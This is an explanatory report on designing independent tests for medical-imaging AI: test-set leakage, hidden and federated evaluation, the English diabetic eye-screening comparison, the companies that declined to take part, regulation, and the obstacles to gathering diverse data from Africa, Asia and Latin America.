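A company that has the test images could easily cheat. The AI that made 175 positive calls on 1,000 X-rays was wrong on 90 of them. At a minute per image, a radiologist could reread those 175 in about three hours. If the radiologist threw out nine in ten of the false positives and wrongly overruled one in twenty of the correct calls, the specificity would rise from 90% to 99%, while the sensitivity would fall only from 85% to 81%. A company could also run a larger model than the one it sells. Even an honest engineer who opens the images to find out why the software crashed may end up adjusting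 the software to fit them.

The images stay on the developers' computers after the test, so they can train the next version on them. If developers are allowed to resubmit, they can also work out the diagnoses, because in a set of 1,000 images, changing one answer raises the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and lowers it by the same amount if it is wrong.

In return, companies keep their software to themselves, the platform doesn't need powerful servers, and small developers avoid the months it can take to repackage a product to run on someone else's machine.

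A time limit would make hand-labelling harder, but it would have to be very tight. In the English eye-screening test described below, the slowest software needed 45 seconds per patient visit, about as long as a person might need for a quick look at an X-ray. A better safeguard is to have the developer rerun 100 randomly chosen images while an observer watches, and require the answers to match the original ones. That would expose most hand-labelling, but it would not stop a developer from training on the images.

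### Test images that a model has already seen

Developers already have public images, and no choice of test design can fix that. Lotfinia and colleagues compared their chest X-ray test images with the published list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO, one of the networks they tested. The list contained 114,625 of the 125,992 test images, or 91%.

| Dataset | Test images | Already in RAD-DINO's pretraining list |
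|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (US) | 44,636 | 40,828 (91%) |
| CheXpert (US) | 29,318 | 29,318 (100%) |
| NIH (US) | 25,596 | 25,596 (100%) |
| PadChest (Spain) | 22,045 | 18,883 (86%) |
| Two Vietnamese datasets | 4,397 | 0 |

The first three rows list the collections Akogo's group planned to start with. RAD-DINO's training data included 96% of the test images drawn from them.

RAD-DINO trained on the images without their diagnoses, which is less serious than training on both. A DenseNet in the same study had trained on data from the same four collections with the labels. If a model is right on 95% of images it has seen and 85% of new ones, it would score 94% on a test set in which it had seen 91% of the images, but 85% in a hospital, where the images would be new to it.

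Lotfinia and colleagues could do this check only because RAD-DINO's list of training data is public. When a company keeps its training data secret, testers have to rely on what the company tells them. A platform therefore needs unpublished images, and it has to keep them unpublished for as long as it uses them.

### Bringing the model to a hidden test set

A sequestered test set is one that developers can't see or download. The organiser keeps the images on its own server, and developers send their software there, as they do for UNICORN. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) used this approach during the pandemic, when its AI Lab called for COVID-19 models and assessed them over 12 to 16 weeks on unseen images from the national COVID-19 chest imaging database. The ITU document has a section on this scheme, and Akogo summarised the scheme for the group in 2021. His group knew of an alternative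 two years before it approved a design that sends the images out.

The best-documented example comes from the English eye-screening test. Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, set out the procedure:

1. The company signs an agreement to use a sample of 6,268 images only for testing and to delete it afterwards. The sample comes without diagnoses, from patients who are not in the real test.
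2. The company packs its software into a container, a sealed bundle that runs on any suitable server, and sends it to the researchers.
3. The researchers run the container on the sample and compare its answers with those the company got on its own computers. If they differ, the company fixes the software and sends it again.
4. The researchers run the software on the hidden images, on a secure server at an NHS trust.
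5. Only the software's answers go to the statisticians, who match them with diagnoses that the hospital has stored separately.

The third step protects the company, which might otherwise blame a bad score on the researchers' installation.

Getting a company's software working on the server took between 96 and 460 days from the invitation. Preparing the software took 121 days on average, and checking and repairing it took another 101. Several companies struggled to make cloud software run offline. One system processed the images in 13.5 hours. Another took 105 days, which the researchers cut to 15 days by running several copies at once. Fajtl and colleagues think that a secure cloud server and a standard format for the software would have avoided many of the delays.

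Keeping the test images hidden doesn't make a test foolproof. The organiser holds a copy of every competitor's software, so companies have to trust the organiser. A company could submit a better version than the one it sells, unless the organiser publishes a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the tested software for buyers to compare with their own copy. Repeated attempts can also inflate a company's score. If a company submits 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and each is tested on 100 positive cases, the best will score about 95% by luck. The organiser should limit the number of attempts and publish the results of all of them.

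General-purpose chatbots are harder to test this way because their makers rarely let the model leave their own servers. The organiser has to send the images through the company's programming interface, which lets the company see them. The company could also change the model between tests. A contract can forbid the company to keep the images, but the organiser can't easily check that it complies.

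### Sending the model round the hospitals

In federated evaluation, the images never leave the hospital. MedPerf, an open platform run by the non-profit consortium MLCommons, is built for this. A committee first defines the task and supplies the software that prepares the data and calculates the scores. Each hospital then prepares and labels its own images, downloads the models, runs them locally and sends back the scores.

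*MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) describes safeguards for testing models on hospital data. A model being tested has no network access, so it can't send images out of the hospital. The hospital has to approve every run and every upload of results, and the platform logs each step. Hospitals and developers register hashes of their data and models, which show whether either has changed between tests. The central server stores neither images nor models.

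The largest trial so far is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a contest for software that outlines brain tumours on MRI. In the challenge's 2022 edition, MedPerf ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents, as Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. Five of the models were new entries, and 36 came from an earlier contest.

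*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at 32 institutions. Eight of them had already supplied test data to an earlier contest. The other 24 added three continents and brought the number of test cases to more than four times the earlier total. The models did well on average, but their accuracy dropped at some institutions, and even the top-ranked model failed badly on individual patients. A test at eight institutions could easily have missed these problems. Zenk and colleagues conclude that the software may need adapting to each institution before widespread use. Staff of four Nigerian institutions are co-authors, so West African hospitals can take part in such a project.

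Federated evaluation also automatically produces separate scores for each hospital, which are needed to work out whether accuracy varies more between countries or between hospitals.

When each hospital keeps its own test data, nobody outside it can check the images or labels. If a model scores badly at one site, the cause may be the model, an unusual scanner or a careless radiologist, and the organisers can't find out which without the hospital's help. Hospitals also decide whether to upload their results, which can bias the average. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% at eight hospitals and 70% at two. The average is 86%, but it rises to 90% if those two hospitals withhold their results. Hospitals should promise, before they see the scores, to upload them, and the platform should list runs that started but never reported results.

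The hospitals need to send the platform the counts for each patient group, because it can't go back to the images later and calculate them. Sensitivities alone aren't enough to combine the results correctly. If the AI found 9 of 10 cases at one hospital and 70 of 100 at another, the average of the two sensitivities is 80%, but the AI found only 72% of all the cases.

Early users of MedPerf complained about thin documentation, poor error logs and too little information about the datasets. Protection for companies' models was still in development in 2023, so a commercial developer had reason to hesitate before sending its software to 32 hospitals.

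| | Images go to the developer | Model goes to a hidden test set | Model goes to each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sees | Every test image | A few sample images and its score | Its score |
| The organiser sees | The answer file | Images, diagnoses and software | Scores from each site |
| The hospital | Gives up a copy of its images | Gives up a copy, or hosts the server | Keeps its images and receives the software |
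| Likeliest failure | Hand-labelling, or training on the test | Companies refuse to send software | Uneven labels, or missing results |

A hidden test set seems the best choice for a test that buyers will rely on, because one independent team can check both the labels and the software. Federated evaluation is better for measuring how much accuracy varies between hospitals, and it may be the only option where images can't legally leave the hospital.

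### Eight systems for diabetic eye screening

The English test is the fullest example of what an independent comparison can show. It used photographs of the retina rather than radiology images, but the method would work for X-rays. The NHS screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the eye. In England, human graders examine more than 12 million photographs a year. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could remove low-risk patients from the queue, leaving the others for human graders.

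Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, used every visit to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. That came to 202,886 visits by 126,365 people, with 1.2 million images, and 201,438 visits had complete grades. About 32% of the visits were by White patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients. No company had used the images to develop its software. (One participant, NEC, also supplies the software in which the programme stores its photographs.)

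Unlike Akogo's group, the researchers calculated in advance how many patients they needed. They started from the rarest and most dangerous stage, proliferative retinopathy, which affects 0.5–1% of patients. A sample of 100,000 visits would have included only 100 to 150 such cases among Black patients, making the margin of error much wider for them than for other groups. The researchers doubled the target to 200,000 visits so that the lower end of the confidence interval would differ by only about one percentage point between the three main ethnic groups.

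Eight of the 25 invited companies took part. The reference standard was the final human grade of the worse eye. "Referable" disease is serious enough for a specialist's assessment. Its mildest form combines slight retinopathy with changes at the macula, the centre of the retina.

| Company | Sensitivity: mild, with macular changes (18,620 cases) | Sensitivity: moderate to severe (3,881) | Sensitivity: proliferative (1,978) | Sensitivity: all referable (24,479) | False positive rate | Visits left for human graders |
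|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 69.5% | 74% |
| EyeNuk | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 39.8% | 49% |
| EyeCheckup | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 60.1% | 65% |
| Evolucare | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34% |
| Artelus | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 44.0% | 50% |
| Remidio | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28% |
| MONA.health | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 23% |
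| Retmarker | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 24.6% | 33% |

All eight systems caught nearly all the severe disease. Most of their misses were mild cases, which human graders also disagree about. Evolucare's system missed about 83 of the 1,978 proliferative cases and NEC's missed about 10, a large enough difference to matter. False positive rates varied far more. Among patients with no visible disease, MONA.health's system flagged 4.3% and NEC's 61.4%.

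Some of these differences come from the decision threshold. NEC's system catches almost every case but sends three-quarters of the visits to a human, while MONA.health's misses more cases and sends fewer visits to a human. Other differences are in quality. EyeNuk's system caught more referable disease than those of Artelus and EyeCheckup and raised fewer false alarms. A buyer could not have known this from the companies' own studies, which tested the systems on different patients.

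Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the first human grader on the two severe stages. This is a little generous, because they counted an AI as correct if it detected any disease, but counted a grader as correct only if the grader said the patient needed a referral (95.8% for proliferative disease). The graders detected some disease in 98.4% of these patients, which is enough to send the images to a second grader, and only three of the eight systems beat that figure. But the comparison also favours the graders, because nobody rechecks 90% of the patients they pass as healthy, so any disease they missed in those patients isn't counted.

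For severe disease, sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups of patients within each system. The researchers found no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. For all referable disease together, the ethnic gaps were larger in some systems:

| Company | White: sensitivity / false positive rate | Black: sensitivity / false positive rate | South Asian: sensitivity / false positive rate |
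|---|---|---|---|
| Artelus | 91.0% / 54.4% | 83.9% / 37.8% | 86.4% / 38.5% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% / 32.5% | 80.3% / 23.6% | 82.8% / 19.4% |
| EyeNuk | 97.8% / 35.8% | 98.5% / 48.1% | 98.3% / 39.7% |
| Evolucare | 92.4% / 25.2% | 87.4% / 26.7% | 89.3% / 25.5% |

The Artelus and Retmarker systems missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients but gave fewer false alarms, the pattern a shared threshold produces when one group's scores are lower. Referable disease was more often mild in Black patients (78%, compared with 70% in White patients), but this explains only one or two of the seven points. Evolucare's system did worse for Black patients on both measures, so moving the threshold would not be enough.

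Age made more difference. Seven of the eight systems had lower sensitivity and higher false positive rates for patients aged 75 and over than for those aged 30 to 44. MONA.health's sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 76.2%, and its false positive rate rose from 11.4% to 16.9%. Older patients' results are probably worse because cataracts and small pupils spoil the photographs. Human graders also did worse with older patients. In a larger set from two London programmes, they referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative disease, but 91.7% of those aged 75 and over.

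### The 17 companies that stayed away

The results describe the companies that agreed to be tested. The enrolment records that Fajtl and colleagues published show what happened to the rest:

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Never replied to the invitation | 4 |
| Expressed interest, then stopped replying | 8 |
| Could not run its software offline | 1 |
| Withdrew after discussions | 4 |
| Took part | 8 |

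The reasons for the four late withdrawals included too little time, software that gave no result specific to diabetic retinopathy, and a lack of confidence that the AI would do well on these images. Buyers would most like to see the companies with that last worry tested. The companies that did not take part included Google Health and Digital Diagnostics, so absence does not mean a company is small or weak. It was uncertain whether seven of the invited products had the right CE mark, so some of the 17 may not have been eligible.

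Six of the eight systems tested exceeded 85% sensitivity for referable disease, the standard that the NHS sets for its human graders. The share of the whole market that would pass could be anywhere from 24% (6 of 25), if all 17 missing systems were below the standard, to 92% (23 of 25), if all were above it. The test can't narrow this range, but the companies' own doubts suggest that the share is below the 75% found among the tested systems.

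Anonymity might persuade more companies to take part, but it makes the results much less useful. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 American test of seven eye-screening systems from five companies. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and the systems did worse than in their makers' own studies. The companies had asked the researchers not to name them, so hospitals learned that some products on the market were poor but not which ones.

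Cleland and colleagues want organisers to accept only companies that agree to have their results published under their own names, and to publish a list of every company invited. They also want organisers to fix the pass mark in advance and repeat the test as new versions appear. Four of the nine authors worked on the English study, which followed most of this advice, so they are partly defending their own method. Naming the companies that declined is still a good idea, and a platform could go further by showing an empty row for each of their products.

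### Who would require the results

The English study's results went to the officials who decide which AI the national eye-screening programme may use. The programme handles more than two million appointments a year, and an earlier estimate put the possible savings from AI at £8–10 million annually. A customer of that size could make the test a condition of the contract, which would solve the problem of the 17 companies much better than inviting them again.

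Neither US nor EU regulators yet require such a test. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices analyse performance by patient group, but its guidance isn't binding.

The FDA may ask for more from generative AI, including new software that drafts radiology reports. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess these devices before and after they go on sale. One idea is that some devices should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do (PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026)). Such an exam would need cases that the developer had never seen and someone to keep them secret, and a platform like the one proposed in 2020 could take on that role.

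Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Guidance on AI is also among the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. But as of December 2026 the exam is still only an idea, and it would not necessarily include separate results by sex or age.

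The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further on paper. It classes most AI medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk. Each device's test data must suit the people it is meant for, and its instructions must state its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them further. Even then, manufacturers could run the tests themselves, and the Act doesn't require anyone to compare rival products on the same patients.

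A British government review of bias in medical devices, prompted by oximeters that work less well on dark skin, concluded that AI devices should be tested where they will be used. The eye-screening study did this for one disease.

Ordinary hospitals have less influence than a national programme, and there is little sign that they insist on results by patient group. Only 14% of the published tests that Walston and colleagues reviewed gave such results. Some companies may show buyers unpublished figures, but the companies would have produced these themselves. A hospital could ask in its tender whether an outside body has tested this version of the software on images the company never held, and what the sensitivity and false positive rate were for men, women and each age group. If enough hospitals asked, companies would have a reason to take part in independent testing.

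## Obstacles to collecting diverse test data

Even if every hospital insisted on an independent test, someone would have to supply images from many countries and from patients of all ages. The sixth premise of the argument is that someone can gather these images. Teams in Uganda, Ethiopia and Mexico have recently done so on a small scale, for one disease at a time. None of the platforms described so far has a worldwide test set for many conditions, and most existing benchmarks rely on images from rich countries.

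### How narrow the existing benchmarks are

Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, reviewed the public medical image analysis contests held between 2018 and 2023. They counted 249 (241 in their methods section), with 458 tasks in total.

| Continent | Share of world population | Share of tasks with data from there |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59.6% | 28.4% |
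| Africa | 17.2% | 1.0% |
| Europe | 9.6% | 75.8% |
| South America | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| North America | 4.7% | 75.3% |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The last column adds up to 184% because a task can use data from several continents. That total is surprisingly high given that the median task had data from a single centre, so the European figure may count some tasks once for each country. Counting this way would hardly change the figure for Africa, which comes to about five tasks.

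These are shares of tasks, not patients, so a contest with 60 test cases counts as much as one with 6,000. The only size Reinke and colleagues could give for African data was 120 training and 60 test cases. If all five African tasks had 60 test cases each, Africa would have supplied 300 of the review's roughly 278,000 test cases, or about 0.1%.

The contests also favour expensive machines. Among tasks that used MRI, CT or ultrasound, 58% used MRI and 7% used ultrasound. American figures from 2016, which Reinke and colleagues offer only as an illustration, put MRI at about 13% of scans of these three types and ultrasound at 47%. Few of the contests apply to a district hospital that has only ultrasound and X-ray machines.

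Organisers reported patients' sex for 30% of tasks and any information about age for 26%. Only 5% of tasks had sufficiently detailed age information. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* documents a further gap in data on young patients.

Finally, 80% of the 398 tasks with standard or interpretable licences had some problem with licensing or access, though not all of these problems were serious. In 20% of tasks, different sources gave conflicting licences for the same data, and in 8% the organisers had published a licence for data that were no longer available. But the most common problem, at 33%, was a restrictive licence combined with compulsory registration, which a hospital might reasonably demand for patients' scans.

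### Finding a patient from age, sex and place

Privacy is the most obvious reason hospitals don't share images, and deleting patients' names is not enough to protect it. In a linkage attack, someone identifies a nameless record by matching its other details to a list that includes names. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his birth date, sex and postcode, which were also on the voter roll.

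The attack works because birth date, sex and district together split people into very small groups. In a district of 100,000 people aged up to 80, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so on average fewer than two people share each one. If a record gives only age in years, sex and country, there are 160 combinations of age and sex in each country. In Ghana, which has about 34 million people, an average of about 200,000 people share each one.

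ITU describes this attack, and the proposal has several defences against it:

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and test radiologists get images without age, gender or country | Looking patients up in a voter list | Matching the image with another image of the same person |
| The platform stores age in years and country, not birth date and town | The same lookup by the expert panel, who see these details | Narrowing the search to one hospital |
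| "Variations of differential privacy" (adding random noise to data), still to be explored | Certainty about any one patient's details | Noise in the ages puts some patients in the wrong age group |
| Developers, hospitals and radiologists register and undergo checks | Anonymous attackers | A dishonest employee of a registered company |

The second defence conflicts with the plan to thank each hospital by name. Suppose one named hospital supplied all the Ghanaian images. If it X-rays 20,000 people a year, an average of about 125 share each combination of age and sex, but there may be only one person of each sex aged 95. The usual safeguard is k-anonymity, which requires every combination in the released data to match at least *k* people. The platform could merge the oldest patients into one band and print "fewer than five" in place of very small counts.

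An X-ray can itself identify a patient. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which neural networks matched two chest X-rays taken years apart to the same patient. An attacker who has an X-ray with a name on it, perhaps from a leaked archive, could search the test images for others of the same patient.

*LAPIS* (2026) measures the risk of re-identifying patients from their images and tries to reduce it, using the public NIH chest X-rays. The strongest attack had an AUC of 0.961 for telling whether two X-rays came from the same patient. After software altered the images to hide the patient's identity, the AUC fell to 0.791. In a test set of 10,000 images, an average of roughly 390 wrong images would look like a better match than the right one before the change, and about 2,090 after it.

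An attacker with 390 candidates usually can't tell which one is the patient. Perhaps one image in 100 shares the patient's age and sex, so knowing both would cut the list to about four. Akogo's group was therefore right to withhold these details from developers, even though doing so doesn't prevent image matching. However, software with a separate threshold for young children needs the patient's age. If the organiser runs the software on a hidden test set, it can supply the age without the developer seeing it.

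Altering the images also lowered the AUC for diagnosis by 0.012, about as much as some of the differences between patient groups that the platform is supposed to detect. Brain scans need their own protection because a head MRI includes the shape of the face. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) studies how to link scans of the same person across datasets.

### Consent, ownership and borders

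The proposal doesn't settle whether patients must agree to the use of their scans. ITU reports that some people think they must, while others think consent is unnecessary because AI for radiology serves the greater good. A platform has to settle this, because each hospital's ethics committee will ask about it.

One way to handle these obstacles is to settle consent, data sharing and ethics approval before collecting any images. For *PaliGemma-CXR* (2025), a model that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, researchers first obtained approval from a hospital ethics committee, covering consent and data-sharing agreements, and then from the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology. Over more than a year, they collected 1,835 images from people with suspected tuberculosis at urban and rural sites in Uganda.

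Hospitals can ask new patients for consent to use their scans, but this doesn't work for archived scans, because many of those patients have moved or died. Asking for consent can also make a test set less diverse. People who are unconscious or very ill can't give it, so the test set leaves out their crooked bedside X-rays, which are hard for AI to interpret.

Ownership matters because test data can be profitable. The FDA-cleared breast-screening product MammoScreen grew out of a public mammography contest, according to Reinke and colleagues. According to ITU's ethics chapter, anyone who owns part of a dataset deserves a share of the profit it generates. The platform's design does not include profit sharing.

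Many hospitals won't let images leave. *Mammogram Analysis with YOLO Models on an Affordable Embedded System* used scans from two Thai cancer hospitals, which keep the images private because of privacy regulations and their own policies. Researchers can request de-identified data. The hospitals and their review boards consider each request, may require a contract, and typically answer within 90 working days, or about four months. This procedure is clear by the standards of the field. Reinke and colleagues cite evidence that authors who promise data "upon request" rarely provide them, and that the promise makes almost no difference to whether they do.

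Some collections already use signed agreements that work across borders. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, researchers get MIMIC-CXR and two Vietnamese chest X-ray datasets from the PhysioNet website under credentialed access. For MIMIC-CXR, they sign a data use agreement and complete training in research on human subjects. CheXpert has its own research use agreement. Akogo's group wanted to start with MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but giving those images to every registered developer would probably break the terms unless each developer also signed. Testing a product for sale may also not count as research.

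The focus group's successor plans an index that would only list datasets, leaving them on their original servers, ITU reports. A planned exchange protocol would attach each dataset's origin, licence and terms of use, such as a ban on commercial use. Together with federated evaluation, the index and protocol would let a Thai hospital take part without sending mammograms abroad.

### Places without data are also without radiologists

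Test images need expert labels, and radiologists are scarcest in the same places as the images. Devex's *Opportunities to improve the future of skilled workforce* cites 2024 figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency of two radiologists per million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 93 in high-income countries. The UK has 103 per million and the EU 127, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*.

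Ghana has a severe shortage of radiologists, even by the highest estimate. Ofori-Manteaw, Ofori and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana*, report 3.1 per million people, while *Characteristics and Distribution of Radiologists in Saudi Arabia* reports 1.7. These rates imply about 105 and 60 radiologists, so the figure of 34 in ITU's document looks out of date.

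The shortage of radiologists rules out the cheapest way of labelling, which is to have software extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Language models can now do this, and *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* tests a system for it, but any such software needs a report. A national audit cited by Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues found that 53.8% of Ghana's X-ray facilities had no radiologist on site. More than half of the facilities said that all their X-rays went unreported, though many take over 10,000 a year. Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues also interviewed eight doctors, one of whom didn't know whether to request a report or wait for one.

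So radiologists would have to read the images specially for the test. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* describes how 17 radiologists labelled 18,000 X-rays from two hospitals for the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR, with three readings per image. At two minutes per reading, this would take 1,800 hours, or about 106 hours per radiologist. In Ghana, 17 people would be about a sixth of all radiologists, if the higher estimate is right. Liberia's two radiologists would need 900 hours each for the same work.

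Using only images that already have reports would save this work but distort the sample. *Programmes for pathology* reports that 74% of Kenyans live in thinly populated rural areas, while 76% of the country's radiologists work in urban ones. In Uganda, 56% of people in towns get the scans they need, compared with as few as 10% in some rural areas. A test score for Uganda would therefore mostly reflect how well the AI works for people in towns.

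Where radiologists are lacking, other staff read the images. *Optimizing Chest X-ray Referral Using Clinical Metadata* reports that health workers with varying amounts of training often interpret chest X-rays in Uganda. For PaliGemma-CXR, trained radiographers and medical officers reviewed the images. If the platform compared results from Uganda and Vietnam, the differences would partly reflect who labelled the images.

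Hospitals can have radiologists elsewhere label the images remotely, and 16.2% of the Ghanaian facilities already rely on remote reporting for their patients. Sourlos and colleagues recommend written labelling instructions for all hospitals, a record of each reader's experience, and closer review of cases on which readers disagree. The platform could also have each country's readers label the same 200 images to measure how far their standards differ. A laboratory test can replace the radiologist for some diseases, as RT-PCR did for COVID-19 in the group's own trial audit. A sputum test could do the same for tuberculosis, which many African hospitals need AI to detect.

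### Records that are missing or don't match

Scoring an AI model by sex or age also requires a record of each patient's sex or age, which collections made for other purposes often lack. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists the information in nine mammography collections. Most included the type of tumour and many included the woman's age, but only two included her ethnicity.

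Even a careful project can have errors in its records. The description of the Ugandan data names Amai hospital as one of the four sources, but the counts list the Ernest Cook institute instead. The counts also add up to 2,028 images, not 1,835. A platform's operators would have to check with the researchers before reporting a score for each facility.

Privacy measures can remove information that testers need. VinDr-CXR has no patient identifiers, so nobody can tell which X-rays belong to the same person. Testers therefore can't make sure that no patient has images in both the training and test sets, or calculate a margin of error that accounts for repeat images. A random code for each patient would fix this, provided that only the hospital can link the code to a name.

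Such a code also lets a hospital add missing details later. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues took race data for the patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from separate releases and joined it to the images. The proposal's spreadsheet could start with sex, age and country, and other details could be added in the same way.

When the records exist but use different categories, researchers can convert them to a common form. *MammoClean* (2025) aims to do this for mammography. Its sources range from Britain's OMI-DB, with images from over 465,000 women, to an Egyptian collection of 326 patients. Despite its small size, the Egyptian collection includes ages, breast density, biopsy-verified results and written reports.

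Translating the records is safe, but "harmonising" the images is not a good idea for a test. ComBat, a common method for harmonising image measurements, removes statistical differences between sites. Sourlos and colleagues point out that it needs the training and test data together, so a hospital can't apply it to each new patient. In a test, it would also remove the differences between hospitals that the platform is meant to measure.

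### Storage, transfer and upkeep

Sending the images is inconvenient but feasible, at least for X-rays and mammograms. A large digital mammogram of 3,328 × 4,096 pixels at two bytes per pixel takes up 27 MB, so 1,000 women with four images each make 109 GB. A hospital with an upload speed of 5 megabits per second would need about two days to send them. CT scans would take much longer.

Keeping a collection available for years is harder. INbreast, a set of 410 mammography images from a hospital in Porto, was released in 2010 and became a standard collection in the field. According to *(KAUH-BCMD) dataset*, it is no longer accessible. Reinke and colleagues found that 3% of the contest websites they reviewed had already stopped working. Datasets can disappear when the people who maintain them change jobs or finish their degrees and nobody pays for the server.

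A hospital can avoid this by depositing its images with an organisation that plans to operate long term. *MammoWise* (2026) uses two such collections, 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 Vietnamese women on PhysioNet and 510 mammograms from India on Figshare. *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* (2025) describes a planned repository, AFRICAI, that would host public imaging datasets from Africa.

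### What hospitals and radiologists would get out of it

Under the proposal, hospitals and expert radiologists would receive a credit on the platform. Developers would pay a moderate registration fee to help maintain it.

Credit motivates academics to share data. Reinke and colleagues found that papers describing contest datasets received a median of 22 citations a year, and they cite a study in economics and political science in which articles with shared data were cited more. Credit means less to the manager of a busy diagnostic centre, who has to find someone to write the ethics application, export the files and remove the names.

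Academic credit is also an obstacle, because researchers cite datasets they can download, while a good test set has to stay hidden. A hospital could publish half its images and hold back the other half, as RSNA did with its 200 chest X-ray studies, and earn citations for the public half.

The fee could pay radiologists to read images as well as fund the website. Suppose that 100 developers pay $1,000 a year each and a radiologist costs $50 an hour. The fees would cover 2,000 hours of reading, slightly more than it would have taken to label VinDr-CXR. But a flat fee of that size would burden a start-up in Accra far more than a large company, so it should depend on the developer's income.

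Hospitals like those in the Ghanaian audit might benefit most from receiving the expert panel's readings in return for their images. If the panel labels an X-ray that nobody at the hospital has reported, the platform could send its reading back under the patient's code. It would come too late for an emergency, but not for a slow-growing tumour or tuberculosis. There is also an ethical reason to return readings, since a panel that sees a likely cancer on an anonymous image ought to be able to warn the patient. The panel's members would need permission to report on patients in another country, which could be a serious legal hurdle.

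Akogo's company, minoHealth, relied on partnerships with two networks of church-run health facilities and two diagnostic centres in Ghana. ITU says that "some" of their images could go to the platform. This is probably the fastest way to get Ghanaian images, but minoHealth would then hold images used to test its competitors, and could train on them. To prevent this, facilities should send their test images straight to the platform.

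### Recent collections from Africa, Asia and Latin America

| Country | Images | Who or what settled the diagnosis | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 1,835 chest X-rays | Radiographers and medical officers | Consent, data-sharing agreements and national approval |
| Ethiopia | 2,560 mammograms from 1,024 women | Biopsy, or 12 months of follow-up | On request, with institutional approval |
| Mexico | Mammograms with clusters of tiny calcium specks | Two breast radiologists | Public |
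| India | 510 mammograms | Radiology reports | Public |

The Ethiopian collection, described in *Hybrid Cross-Modal Attention Network for Early Breast Cancer Detection* (2026), comes closest to what the platform needs. Four referral hospitals had kept mammograms from 2018 to 2022 and the biopsy results, so the researchers could build a strong reference standard from existing records. Half of the images show cancer. If half of the women also had cancer, the collection includes about 512 cases, or roughly 100 in each of five age bands if the ages were evenly spread.

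The dataset still does not represent Ethiopian women in general. The researchers excluded women with incomplete records, women without cancer who had less than a year of follow-up, and images with serious flaws. Women who live far from a referral hospital are more likely to miss follow-up visits, and flawed images are among the edge cases the platform is meant to include.

*Mexican dataset of digital mammograms (MEXBreast) with suspicious clusters of microcalcifications* describes the only public Mexican collection with such clusters labelled. The listed details include the scanner, the resolution and the position of each cluster, but not the woman's age. The images are in PNG format, which is convenient for researchers but differs from the files that hospital software receives.

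Each of these projects covered one type of image and a narrow medical question. Local doctors or researchers did much of the work, and in Uganda and Ethiopia they dealt with committees in their own country. *Accelerating the implementation of digital pathology in India* reports that Indian research centres, hospitals and universities have similarly pooled microscope images, and that cancer imaging collections are under way. These examples suggest that a platform would do better to fund ten local projects, each with the same spreadsheet and labelling instructions, than to open a website and wait for hospitals to register. *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* also proposes contests on set themes as an incentive to collect local data.

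### Synthetic images

Image generators seem to offer a way around all these obstacles. If there are too few X-rays of older women, software can produce more without consent forms or transferring data across borders.

*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator on real skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI. The training uses rare combinations of disease and patient group more often and gives extra rewards for images that doctors consider true to the disease. Li and colleagues then used the generated images to help train classifiers. On their fairness measures, the gaps between groups shrank by 80% for chest X-rays and 35% for brain MRI, while accuracy stayed competitive.

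That result is about training, and flawed images do more harm in a test. Li and colleagues also showed experts pairs of real and generated images and asked which better matched the features of the disease. The experts chose the generated image in 25% of comparisons for brain MRI, 55% for chest X-rays and 85% for skin. The low figure for brain MRI means that the generated scans often lost signs of disease. The high figure for skin would also be a problem in a test, because images that show a disease more clearly than real ones make the AI's job too easy.

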